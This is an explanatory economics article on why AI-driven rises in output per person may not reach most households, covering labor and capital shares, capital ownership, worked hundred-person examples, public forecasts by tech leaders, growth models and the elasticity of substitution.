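# Who owns the capital behind AI abundance forecasts, and what per-capita averages hide

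## How can output per person soar while most people gain little?

An AI abundance forecast is a claim or model in which artificial intelligence raises output per person many times over. Output per person, which official statistics report as GDP per capita, is a country's total production in a year divided by its population. It is the most common single measure of how rich a country is, and abundance forecasts usually use either it or the closely related income per person. Both are averages, calculated without any information about who received what. Whether a tenfold rise would reach most households depends on how income is divided between work and property, and on who owns the property.

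### The terms

A per-capita average is a mean, the total divided by the number of people. The median is the income of the household in the middle, with half of households above it and half below. One enormous income raises the mean but leaves the median unchanged. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) puts the median U.S. household income at $87,460 in 2025. *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026) reports from the same data that the top fifth of households received 52.4 percent of all household income and the bottom fifth 3 percent. Since each fifth contains 20 percent of households, the average household in the top fifth received 2.6 times the mean, and the average household in the bottom fifth received 15 percent of it.

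Countries with similar medians can also have very different averages. In an older comparison from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, the median person in Cameroon and the median person in China each consumed about $3.25 a day, although China's GDP per capita was about 3.5 times as high. *The Median Is the Message* (Birdsall and Meyer, 2014) concludes that a survey-based median is a far better indicator of typical well-being than GDP per capita. Inequality doesn't explain all of such a gap, because GDP includes investment and government services, which surveys of household consumption leave out. The World Economic Forum (2016) adds that some people misreport their income or refuse to answer, and that shrinking households lose the savings of living together, which slows the growth of the median as statisticians usually calculate it.

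Capital means everything productive that someone can own, such as robots, data centers, software, AI models, buildings and land. ("Robots" here means all machines and software, including AI models, that do work people were paid to do.) The labor share is the part of total income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. The capital share is the rest, which goes to the owners of capital as profit, interest, dividends and rent. Capital ownership is how claims on the capital share are spread across people.

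Ownership of capital affects incomes only in proportion to capital's share of national income. Trammell illustrates this with carrots in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation. Two private firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this adds very little to income inequality because carrots bring in a tiny part of national income. If capital also brought in only a tiny part of national income, it would hardly matter for incomes that a few people owned most of it.

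### From the average to a household

The Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, splits household income into earnings from work and earnings from capital. That split is enough to connect any household to the average. Write a household's income as its wage plus the return on its capital, w + r × k, where k is the capital it owns and r is the yearly return on each unit. Then divide by mean income. The mean wage over mean income is the labor share, and the mean return on capital over mean income is the capital share, so:

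> household income ÷ mean income = labor share × (household wage ÷ mean wage) + capital share × (household capital ÷ mean capital)

Whatever the technology, a household that earns the average wage and owns no capital has, by simple accounting, an income equal to the labor share times mean income. If the labor share is 60 percent, the household gets 60 percent of mean income, and if the share is 5 percent, it gets 5 percent.

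The formula assumes that every household earns the same return on each unit of capital. According to Meade's *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the wealthiest 5 percent in Britain owned 75 percent of personal property around 1960 and received 92 percent of the income from it. Meade guessed that this was because rich people get better advice and can spread their risks. When richer households earn higher returns, the formula understates incomes at the top unless each household's capital is measured by the income it earns.

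Meade applied the same accounting to groups. A group's share of all income is its share of property income times the capital share, plus its share of earnings times the labor share. Meade roughly estimated that the 5 percent of Britons with the highest incomes received 66 percent of property income and 17 percent of earnings in 1959. With a labor share of 85 percent, they received 24 percent of all income. Meade calculated that if automation cut the labor share to 75 percent and changed nothing else, their share would rise to 29 percent.

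### A hundred people and a tenfold rise

Some models of full automation imply a drop in the labor share much larger than ten points, so a hypothetical economy with a larger drop is a useful example.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 people earn the same wage and together produce 10,000 a year, an average of 100 each. The labor share is 60 percent, close to the 58.4 percent that *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites from official data for the United States in 2019. Ten people own 90 percent of the capital, and the other 90 share the rest equally.

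Wages total 6,000, or 60 each, and capital earns 4,000. The ninety split a tenth of the capital income, 400, so each gets 4.4 on top of a wage of 60, or 64.4 in total. The ten split the remaining 3,600, so each gets 360 on top of the same wage, or 420 in total. The formula gives the same answer for the ninety. Each holds 0.11 of the mean amount of capital, so each one's income is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.644 of the mean income of 100.

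Now robots raise output tenfold, to 100,000, while the labor share falls to 5 percent. Wages total 5,000, or 50 each. Capital income is 95,000. The ninety split 9,500 of it, or 105.6 each, and the ten split the other 85,500, or 8,550 each.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person (the mean) | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Wage | 60 | 50 | down 17% |
| Each of the ninety (the median) | 64.4 | 155.6 | 2.4 times |
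| Each of the ten | 420 | 8,600 | 20 times |
| Everyone, if all owned equal capital | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |

The ninety come out ahead only because each owned a little capital. Their wages fell, so someone with no capital would have gone from 60 to 50 while output grew tenfold. Meade had this possibility in mind when he warned that discussions of automation dwelt on rising output per head and what to do with the leisure, while the harder problem was a world in which "practically the whole of the output goes to a few property owners".

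The example is generous in assuming that everyone earns the same wage, both before and after. Leigh (2026) argues in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that the real economy could also become more unequal even if pay gaps narrow, because the return to wealth rises. AI assistance raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 15 percent overall and by around 30 percent for the less experienced and less skilled, which should narrow pay gaps.

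The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when all incomes are equal, to 1, when one person has everything. In the example it rises from 0.32 to 0.76, though no one's relative wage or relative capital changes. Milanovic (2017), in *Increasing Capital Income Share and Its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*, explains why. Each source of income adds to the overall Gini its share of total income, times its own Gini, times a term that comes close to 1 when the people who get most of that income are also the richest overall. Here wages have a Gini of 0, capital income has a Gini of 0.8, and the ten owners are the richest, so as capital's share of income rises from 0.4 to 0.95, the overall Gini rises from 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

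Milanovic concludes from this rule that a rising capital share is not a problem in itself. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, the Gini of capital income would be zero, and the capital share could rise to any level without making incomes less equal. The effect of a concentrated type of income also depends on who receives it. Unemployment benefits go to few people in any year, and their Gini is above 0.9, yet they reduce inequality because the recipients are mostly poor. Capital income is concentrated among the rich, and in the United States its Gini is above 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for labor income.

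### When the wage itself falls

Autor and Kausik write the wage as the labor share times output per worker, so a wage falls only if the labor share shrinks by a larger factor than output per worker grows. In the example, the labor share shrank by a factor of 12, from 60 percent to 5, while output per worker grew by a factor of 10, so the wage fell by only a sixth, from 60 to 50. With a labor share of 6 percent, the wage would have stayed at 60, and with 20 percent it would have more than tripled, to 200, even though owners would have taken four-fifths of output.

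A falling labor share is weak evidence that workers are getting poorer in absolute terms. Autor and Kausik estimate that it accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth in the United States from 1954 to 2019, because the automation that reduced labor's share raised output by more than enough to compensate. Their model assumes competitive markets. If the share fell because firms gained market power, they expect wages to fall too, with no gain in output to make up for it. Their theory also allows for a labor share below which further automation lowers wages, and the American data never come near a labor share of 5 percent. They add that a falling labor share necessarily raises inequality when capital ownership is as uneven as it is.

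The formula also gives pay per worker, not pay per person. In the example, all 100 people keep their jobs. If automation put half of them out of work, the other half's wages could hold steady while the median person's income from work fell to zero or close to it.

### One average, several outcomes

The example has only two classes, and Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, objects to that view of the economy because neither workers nor owners are a uniform group. The objection is fair, and adding a third tier changes the result. Barr's figures for the United States put less than 3 percent of wealth with the bottom half of households and 59 percent with the top tenth. Suppose the bottom fifty people own 3 percent of the capital, the next forty own 38 percent and the top ten own 59 percent. With the same tenfold rise in output and the same fall in the labor share,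 income rises from 62.4 to 107 for each of the bottom fifty, from 98 to 952.5 for each of the middle forty, and from 296 to 5,655 for each of the top ten. Many more people gain substantially than in the two-class example, and the middle forty almost keep pace with the mean, but half the population still gains only about 70 percent while output rises by 900 percent. This version also treats all wealth, including houses, as if it earned the same return, which overstates the middle group's gains if the gains go mainly to companies that own robots.

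Transfers can change the result as much as ownership can. If a government in the two-class version taxes capital income at 25 percent and pays the proceeds out equally, and the tax does not reduce output, each person receives 237.5. Each of the ninety then has 366.7 instead of 155.6, and each of the ten has 6,700 instead of 8,600, while output per person stays at 1,000.

Some owners may live abroad, and then even the mean income of residents falls short of output per person. This happens in Ireland, where foreign multinationals produce a large part of the output. Irish GDP per head was €110,365 in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Main Aggregates, 2020-2025* (2026). A net €173 billion, or 29 percent of GDP, went abroad as income, which left €78,672 per head. A modified official figure that also removes other distortions, mainly depreciation of intellectual property and leased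 aircraft, was €61,183 per head, or 55 percent of GDP per head. GDP rose 8.0 percent in 2025, while household spending rose 2.6 percent, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Key Findings* (2026). A country with many foreign-owned data centers could see a similar gap between growth in output and gains for households.

### What the average is good for

Output per person is still useful. Meade, who worried about ownership more than most economists of his time, wrote that it determines the total real income available to distribute. If 100 people share an output of 10,000, no tax, transfer or reform of ownership can give all of them more than 100 each, but with an output of 100,000 they can each receive 1,000.

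GDP per capita has also been a decent guide to ordinary people's living standards. Marginal Revolution University's *Real GDP Per Capita and the Standard of Living*, a teaching resource, notes that as GDP per capita rises, people tend to live longer and get more education, and the incomes of the poorest tend to rise too. One reason may be that most income has come from work. Trammell puts the capital share in developed countries at between 20 and 40 percent historically, so as long as relative wages held roughly steady, most households' incomes had to rise with the average. That link would weaken if the labor share fell, as it would in the more extreme abundance forecasts.

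Even in the example's concentrated outcome, each of the ninety ends up with 155.6, more than the 100 they would have had under an equal division of the old output. The hypothetical person with no capital, who lives on a wage of 50, is clearly worse off. A payment of 10 to each of the 100 people would bring that person back to 60 and use 1 percent of the new output.

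## What do forecasts of AI abundance say about who owns the machines?

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026). By 2035, the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts is nearly a quadrillion dollars. The forecasts differ on total output, which determines mean income. In the income formula above, a household's income relative to the mean depends on the labor share and on how much capital it owns compared with the average. Anyone who forecasts abundance for everyone therefore needs a view on who will own capital, or on how people without it will get an income.

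Some public forecasts of AI abundance leave out ownership. Some predict that goods will become so cheap that income will hardly matter. Others promise government payments, which would add a term to the formula without changing who owns the capital. A few propose giving people shares, which would change how much capital each household owns. The best-known forecasters have often taken more than one of these approaches.

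### Musk's universal high income

Elon Musk runs Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he called robotics and AI "the path to abundance for all". He has also proposed a "universal high income", an unconditional payment that would usually come from the government, but Fortune (2026) observed in February that he had said little else about it. The phrase plays on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone that is large enough to cover basic needs. Musk was already using the phrase at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, but he did not explain there how a high income would differ from a basic one, as Kanchwala (2026) points out in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*.

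In an April 2026 post reported by The Washington Times (2026), Musk wrote that checks from the federal government were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He argued that the checks would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would raise output by much more than the money supply grew.

The post names who would send the checks but not where the money would come from. A government can tax, borrow or create money, and Musk's remark about the money supply suggests that he had creating it in mind. *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* calls his prediction about inflation possible but naive and oversimplified. Even if he is right about inflation, new money would not pay for much. Suppose the people in the hundred-person economy hold government-issued money worth a fifth of a year's output, and output per person grows 20 percent in one year to 1,000.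 With steady prices, the government could issue new money worth about 33 per person that year, which is a thirtieth of mean income and less than the wage of 50 in the example. To pay everyone a high income, the government would have to tax the owners of the robots, borrow from them, or own robots itself.

By July, Musk was giving the purest version of the cheap-goods answer, predicting that payments would be irrelevant. He told *The Economist* that money would not matter by 2036, because people want it only for goods and services, and machines would make more of both than anyone could consume. He expected falling prices to be the main economic problem of the period, according to *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

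At the White House on September 29, Musk again spoke of universal high income and called an "age of abundance" by far the most likely outcome. This time he also played down unemployment, saying that jobs had always changed and that demand for workers was strong. He promised everyone in the world better medical care than he could get. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, notes that nobody has yet demonstrated the technology, the economics or the means of distribution for this at the scale Musk imagines.

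Within six months, Musk had offered checks for the unemployed, an end to money, and a future with plenty of jobs. These are hard to combine into one plan, though they could describe different stages of a transition. None of them would change who owns the robots. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* points out that Musk stands to make a great deal of money if Optimus replaces human workers.

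### Taxes, accounts and shares

Vinod Khosla, the founder of the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, is just as optimistic about the technology but more explicit about ownership. He told Fortune (2026) that AI could automate 80 percent of current jobs by 2030 and that the split of income between labor and capital would shift dramatically. In July, when Musk predicted the end of money, Khosla added the condition "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

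"Permits" could mean that politicians must not block the technology, or that they must share out what it produces. Lichtenberg takes Khosla to mean the second, with abundance and its fair distribution as separate problems. On that reading, Khosla concedes that sharing the gains depends on politics, which Musk's forecast leaves out. If income shifts toward capital and politicians do nothing, the gains go to whoever owns the capital. But Khosla's remark does not specify how the gains would be shared, whether by a tax, a payment or a transfer of shares.

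Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has moved in a similar direction. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) was mostly about what powerful AI could do for health, science and poor countries. It mentioned a large universal basic income, which Amodei expected to be only a small part of a solution. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published two years later, gave distribution much more attention. Policymakers have long assumed that growth is fragile, so they weigh the benefits of reducing inequality against the drag from higher taxes. Amodei suspects that AI could overturn this assumption by speeding up science and business, which could make growth rapid and robust. The same general abilities could let AI replace human thinking across many jobs at once, leaving the economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

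He first proposes better data on job losses and incentives to keep people employed, such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he thinks a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggests a universal basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and mentions universal capital accounts as another option.

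A tax on companies or capital gains takes part of the income from capital but leaves the capital with its owners, so the payments last only as long as governments keep collecting the tax, whereas a capital account gives a person assets. Amodei's essay gives no tax rates or payment amounts, so we can't judge the size of the effect. It does give a reason to think the taxes would be affordable, since an economy that grows quickly whatever the government does would lose little from them. The 25 percent tax in the hundred-person economy rested on the same assumption.

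Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned in *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) that power would shift further from labor to capital and that, if policy did not adapt, most people would end up worse off than they were in 2021. He proposed an American Equity Fund, to which large companies would pay a tax of about 2.5 percent of their market value every year, in shares, and owners of private land would pay about 2.5 percent of its value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash to every adult. Altman estimated that within a decade this could provide $13,500 per adult per year.

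For a household with two adults, that comes to $27,000, or about 31 percent of the median U.S. household income in 2025 (without adjusting for inflation since 2021). This would substantially supplement a typical income but not replace it. The shares could matter more in the long run, although the transfer is slow. After ten yearly payments of 2.5 percent, the original shareholders of a taxed company would still hold about 78 percent of it. The public would have received the other 22 percent in equal portions, which would stay spread out only if people did not sell.

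The same essay also relied on cheap goods. Altman imagined robots building a house "on land you already own", with materials and solar power from the site, so that the house would cost little more than renting the robots. The family in this example owns the land but rents the robots from someone else. He expected the rent to fall once robots build other robots, but a family without land would still need to buy some.

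In a May 2026 interview, Altman no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough and preferred to give citizens a stake in AI, through public wealth funds or "universal basic compute" (computing capacity), according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). OpenAI has proposed a national fund of this kind, with some of the initial money coming from AI companies. Altman also still emphasizes low prices, saying at an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock that he wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter" (Rev, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*).

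### Growth models with one household

Unlike speeches and essays, which can be vague about ownership, a mathematical model has to specify who receives the income. Many growth models use a representative household, one imagined household that stands for everyone and owns all the capital.

*GATE* (2025) is a model of this type from the research institute Epoch AI. Investment in computing and research makes AI more capable, so it automates more tasks and raises world output. Part of that output pays for more computing. Epoch AI (2025) found that growth in the model during automation was 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year, or roughly 6 to 60 percent. When Epoch AI later added frictions, such as uncertainty among investors and displaced workers who do not find new tasks, growth still reached 12 percent a year by the time machines could do 40 percent of tasks.

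Epoch AI rightly advises against treating these results as precise predictions. Under the model's default settings, 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, immediately goes into AI development.

GATE does not specify who owns the capital. An imaginary social planner decides how much the world invests and consumes, aiming to maximize the representative household's lifetime consumption. The model's results include output, consumption and investment but no prices, wages or interest rates. Without a wage there is no labor share, so GATE cannot show how income divides between workers and owners, or among owners. A user can choose to have workers leave the labor force permanently when machines take over their tasks. Consumption per person can still rise sharply, and the model assumes that the workers who left share in it because they belong to the single household.

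Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, do have wages in their model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task humans can. They treat all work as a collection of small tasks of differing complexity, with machines taking over the simpler ones first. Their four scenarios differ in how quickly the remaining tasks run out:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
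|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left for people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

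In Korinek and Suh's model, output grows by about 2 percent a year under business as usual and by 18 percent a year after full automation, doubling about every four years. Wages do not collapse in every version of the model. When Korinek and Suh let AI automate research as well, technology eventually improves so fast that wages rise without limit, though labor's share of income still falls. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even if some tasks always remain for people.

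The household in the model owns one unit of labor and all the capital. Its income is the wage plus the return on that capital, which together equal total output:

> w × 1 + R × K = Y

Here w is the wage, R is the return on each unit of capital before depreciation, K is the amount of capital and Y is output. If the wage collapses while output rises, capital income makes up the whole difference, and the same household receives it. In the earlier formula, the household always earns the mean wage and owns the mean amount of capital. Its income divided by mean income is therefore the labor share plus the capital share, which is always 1. Equal ownership follows from the choice of household, whatever the model assumes about AI.

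With Korinek and Suh's settings, the wage falls from about 1.4 units to 0.5. By the time output reaches ten times its starting level, the representative household is ten times richer, but the labor share is down to about 2.3 percent. A person who owns nothing and lives on wages alone then has 36 percent of the old wage, or 2.3 percent of mean income.

A person with no capital could do better by saving. After full automation, capital in the model earns 40 percent a year after depreciation. If this person could invest at that return and were as patient as the representative household, they would at first spend only 0.275 out of their wage of 0.5 and save the rest. Their spending would then grow by 18 percent a year and return to 1.4 after about nine years. They would never catch up with people who started with capital, because everyone's spending grows at the same rate. Whether a near-total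 loss of labor's value leads to lasting poverty therefore depends on whether people can afford to save 45 percent of a collapsed wage, and whether anyone will sell them a share in the machines on the same terms as everyone else.

This calculation also shows why a modeler may reasonably use one household. If everyone has the same preferences of this kind and can invest at the same return, total saving and output are the same however the capital is divided, so a researcher can estimate how fast the economy could grow without considering ownership. Epoch AI writes in *GATE* that using a planner also avoids "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", such as how much market power AI companies will have. It suggests that the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the important markets turn out to be competitive. Korinek and Suh's model has no market imperfections, so its competitive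 outcome is also the best possible one. Models with many different households are also harder to solve, which matters for a tool like GATE that recalculates while the user watches.

Meade's figures on British property suggested that rich owners earned higher returns than other people. If that continues, the distribution of capital will affect who owns the next generation of machines. In the long run, the single household in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios reinvests 56 percent of output, and whoever does that investing owns the new capital. A model with one household can't show whether many people or few do the investing. Its growth results may be sound, but an 18 percent growth rate in such a model is not evidence that most people would gain.

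In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh let workers vary in skill. If there is no limit to how complex work can get, an ever-smaller group at the top can earn wages that rise without limit, while everyone else's pay falls to the return on a unit of capital. The extension leaves out differences in what people own. In their conclusion, Korinek and Suh list a fuller analysis of distribution among the next steps.

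### What economists expect for wealth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on both growth and ownership, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The participants were 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They forecast the U.S. economy as they expected it to develop, and again assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. The economists gave the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, a 14 percent chance on average.

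The survey measured inequality by the share of all wealth held by the richest 10 percent of households. That share was 71.2 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 62.7 and 73.2 percent since the 1980s. If progress is rapid, the median forecast is 75 percent in 2030 and 80 percent in 2050. The top tenth last held that much in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In the same scenario, the economists' median forecast for growth is 3.5 percent a year by the late 2040s, compared with 2.5 percent unconditionally. The faster growth would make the economy 25 percent larger by 2050.

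Combining these forecasts gives a rough picture of what happens to the other 90 percent of households. If total wealth grows in step with output, the top tenth's wealth in the rapid scenario would reach about 2.6 times its 2025 level by 2050, and everyone else's about 1.6 times. If growth were instead 2.5 percent a year and wealth shares stayed at their 2023 values, both groups' wealth would reach about 1.85 times its 2025 level. The bottom 90 percent would therefore own about 13 percent less in the rapid scenario than in the slower one, though still more than today. These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. The top tenth's share might rise even without rapid AI, wealth might not track output, and combined medians from separate questions are not any single person's forecast.

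The economists' growth forecast is also far from abundance. They expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year in Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, compared with 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios, although the two describe AI of roughly comparable ability. In written explanations, the economists cited slow adoption, an aging population, and shortages of energy, chips and data centers. AI experts had a higher median forecast, 5.3 percent for the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views on how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views on how quickly it would arrive. Economists expect wealth to become more concentrated even though they do not expect output to grow dramatically.

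The sample is a weakness. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 90 economists finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The participants were younger and more often European than the economists invited, though weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference. The questions also covered all wealth, including houses and pensions, so the answers do not show who the respondents think will own AI companies or robots.

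Participants then judged six policies: retraining, better unemployment insurance, a universal basic income, a job guarantee, a tax on compute, and a large federal program to speed up AI research. Among economists, 71.8 percent supported retraining. A universal basic income had the support of 37.4 percent of economists and 47.9 percent of the public, and economists expected it to lower labor force participation by 2 percentage points. None of the six policies would give households shares in companies or any other capital.

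## When would automation move income from workers to owners?

Capital's share of income has historically stayed between 20 and 40 percent, which is surprising because each worker now has far more capital to work with. In some models of full automation, labor's share falls to 5 percent or less, which would break with that record. Economists explain the record mainly by the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, and much of the dispute about AI and incomes is over how AI would affect that elasticity.

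### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly firms respond when one input becomes more expensive relative to the other. In an example from Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is 2. If they used only 5 percent more, it would be 0.5.

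Economists build this number into a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of capital and labor. In the standard version the elasticity stays the same however much capital there is:

> Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital in production.

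In a competitive market, each unit of capital earns its marginal product, which is the extra output that one more unit would add. Differentiating the formula gives a × (Y/K)^(1 − ρ). Multiplying by K gives total capital income, and dividing by Y gives the capital share, a × (K/Y)^ρ. The same steps for labor give a labor share of (1 − a) × (L/Y)^ρ. Dividing one share by the other removes output:

> capital share ÷ labor share = a ÷ (1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ

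More capital per worker raises the capital share if σ is above 1 (ρ is positive) and lowers it if σ is below 1 (ρ is negative). If σ is 1, the shares stay fixed at a and 1 − a.

Suppose the capital share starts at one third and capital grows tenfold, while the workforce and the technology stay the same.

| Elasticity | Capital share after | Output | Wage | Total income of owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
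| 0.5 | 5% | up 43% | up 104% | down 80% |
| 1 | 33% | up 115% | up 115% | up 115% |
| 2 | 61% | up 196% | up 72% | up 444% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have ten times as many machines but earn 80 percent less from them in total. Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compare such owners to people who sell water from oases in a desert. Each seller gains by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that their combined income shrinks and everyone who drinks water benefits.

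Wages rise in every row. The wage is proportional to output raised to the power 1/σ, so with an elasticity of 2, output multiplies by 2.96 and the wage by the square root of that, 1.72. Even with an infinite elasticity, the wage would stay the same rather than fall. So in this model, extra capital alone can shrink labor's share of income but can't lower wages.

### When machines take over tasks

For wages to fall, something else has to change, usually what machines can do. The task model, developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, distinguishes adding more machines, such as a second excavator on a building site, from expanding what machines can do, such as inventing an excavator that drives itself. Restrepo's *Automation* (2023) reviews the research built on this model.

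Like Korinek and Suh's model, this one treats production as a long list of tasks. Machines do the tasks they can do more cheaply than people, and people do the rest. An invention changes which tasks each does. In the simplest version, every task takes an equal and fixed share of spending, so if machines do 30 of 100 tasks, the capital share is 30 percent and the labor share is 70 percent. Suppose machines become able to do ten more tasks, while the number of machines and workers stays fixed.

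The displacement effect is the loss of those ten tasks. The same number of workers crowds into fewer tasks, and the labor share drops to 60 percent. If output did not change, the wage would fall by 14 percent.

The productivity effect works against this. Firms hand tasks to machines because the machines are cheaper, and the saving raises output, which raises the value of the work people still do. The cheaper the machines, the larger the effect. If they could do the ten tasks at half the workers' cost before the change, output rises by 5 percent, but the wage still falls by 10 percent. If they could do the tasks at a twentieth of the cost, output rises by 32 percent and the wage rises by 13 percent. The wage stays the same if the machines start at about one sixth of the workers' cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it replaces people without making production much cheaper,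 and in their model this kind is worse for wages.

New tasks are the last part of the model. If ten new tasks that only people can do replace ten old tasks that machines were doing, the labor share returns to 70 percent. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulates an economy in which the labor share dips while AI spreads, then settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear and at about 60 percent if enough appear to balance automation. The strength of new tasks is an input to the simulation, so these figures do not show which outcome is more likely.

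### The wage and the labor share have different thresholds

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) models firms that combine ordinary physical capital with a mixture of labor and AI capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily AI replaces labor in that mixture. In this model, more AI lowers labor's share of income whenever σ is above 1, but it lowers the wage only when σ is above 1/0.33, or about 3, where 0.33 is physical capital's share of income. When σ is between 1 and about 3, more AI raises the wage while lowering labor's share.

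Wabenga Yango's main case has an elasticity of 2. A 10 percent increase in AI capital raises output per worker by 1.38 percent (the productivity effect). The displacement effect subtracts 1.03 percentage points, so the wage rises by 0.35 percent.

Wages can fall here, unlike in the tenfold case, because this calculation holds physical capital fixed. AI that can replace workers almost perfectly then has the same effect as a large influx of new workers sharing the same buildings and equipment. If investors added buildings and equipment to match, much of the downward pressure on wages would disappear.

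Wabenga Yango regards an elasticity above 3 as implausible because most of the estimates he cites for capital and labor fall between 0.4 and 0.7, and the high ones reach about 1.3. But these estimates are based on past machines, and he acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. An AI that could do nearly any job would have a high elasticity almost by definition.

In Autor and Kausik's theory, further automation lowers wages once the labor share is below a threshold that depends only on how much capital each worker has. They estimate that all twelve industrialized countries they studied are above this threshold, and that in the United States a 1 percent fall in the labor share (for example, from 60 to 59.4 percent) would raise wages by about 2.4 percent. The size of this effect is hard to trust because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which changes with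 the units used to measure capital.

### Why Trammell and Patel expect a break with the past

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that capital and labor have been complements, so that each became more valuable when the other was plentiful, and that full automation would end this. They were partly replying to the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* held that inequality tends to grow without limit because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Piketty also argued that capital's share of income tends to rise as capital accumulates, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1.

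Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A review they cite, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. Among countries with the most advanced technology, capital's share of income tends to be smaller where there is more capital per worker, as we would expect if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1.

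Inventors' choices are further evidence of this. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that did the same work, a 1 percent improvement in the robots would be worth ten times as much as a 1 percent improvement in the workers. But most innovation has aimed to save labor, which suggests that labor has been the scarce input. If machines had been able to replace people all along, capital could also have sustained growth by itself, and each improvement in technology would have raised the growth rate permanently. Instead, the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries.

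Piketty's evidence was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that the capital share also dipped. With an elasticity below 1, the share should have risen. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, which could have held down capital income. Two countries in one period are weak evidence against estimates from dozens of studies.

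Rognlie (2016) adds that the long-term rise in capital's share of income, after subtracting depreciation, came entirely from housing in large developed countries. He also argues that Piketty's account needs a much higher elasticity of substitution between capital and labor than the research supports. Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* explains that this is because firms have to replace worn-out capital. Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year and 5 points of that go to replacement. If capital grows by 25 percent and the return falls to 8 percent, total capital income before depreciation is unchanged, but owners keep a quarter less because their net return drops from 5 percent to 3.

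Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. This would change the production function. Labor would no longer limit output, so each new robot would stay useful however many there were, and the owners' share of income would approach 100 percent. Piketty's account would then be correct, which is why they call him wrong about the past and probably right about the future.

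### Wages after full automation

A labor share near zero does not settle what happens to pay. Trammell sets out the possibilities in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025):

| After full automation | Wage |
|---|---|
| Machines replace people imperfectly, and nothing else is scarce | Rises |
| Machines replace people perfectly, and nothing else is scarce | Could rise, fall or stay the same |
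| Machines replace people perfectly, and land or other resources are scarce | Falls |
| Capital moves from workers' tools to robots that work alone | Falls, unless the tools improve fast enough |

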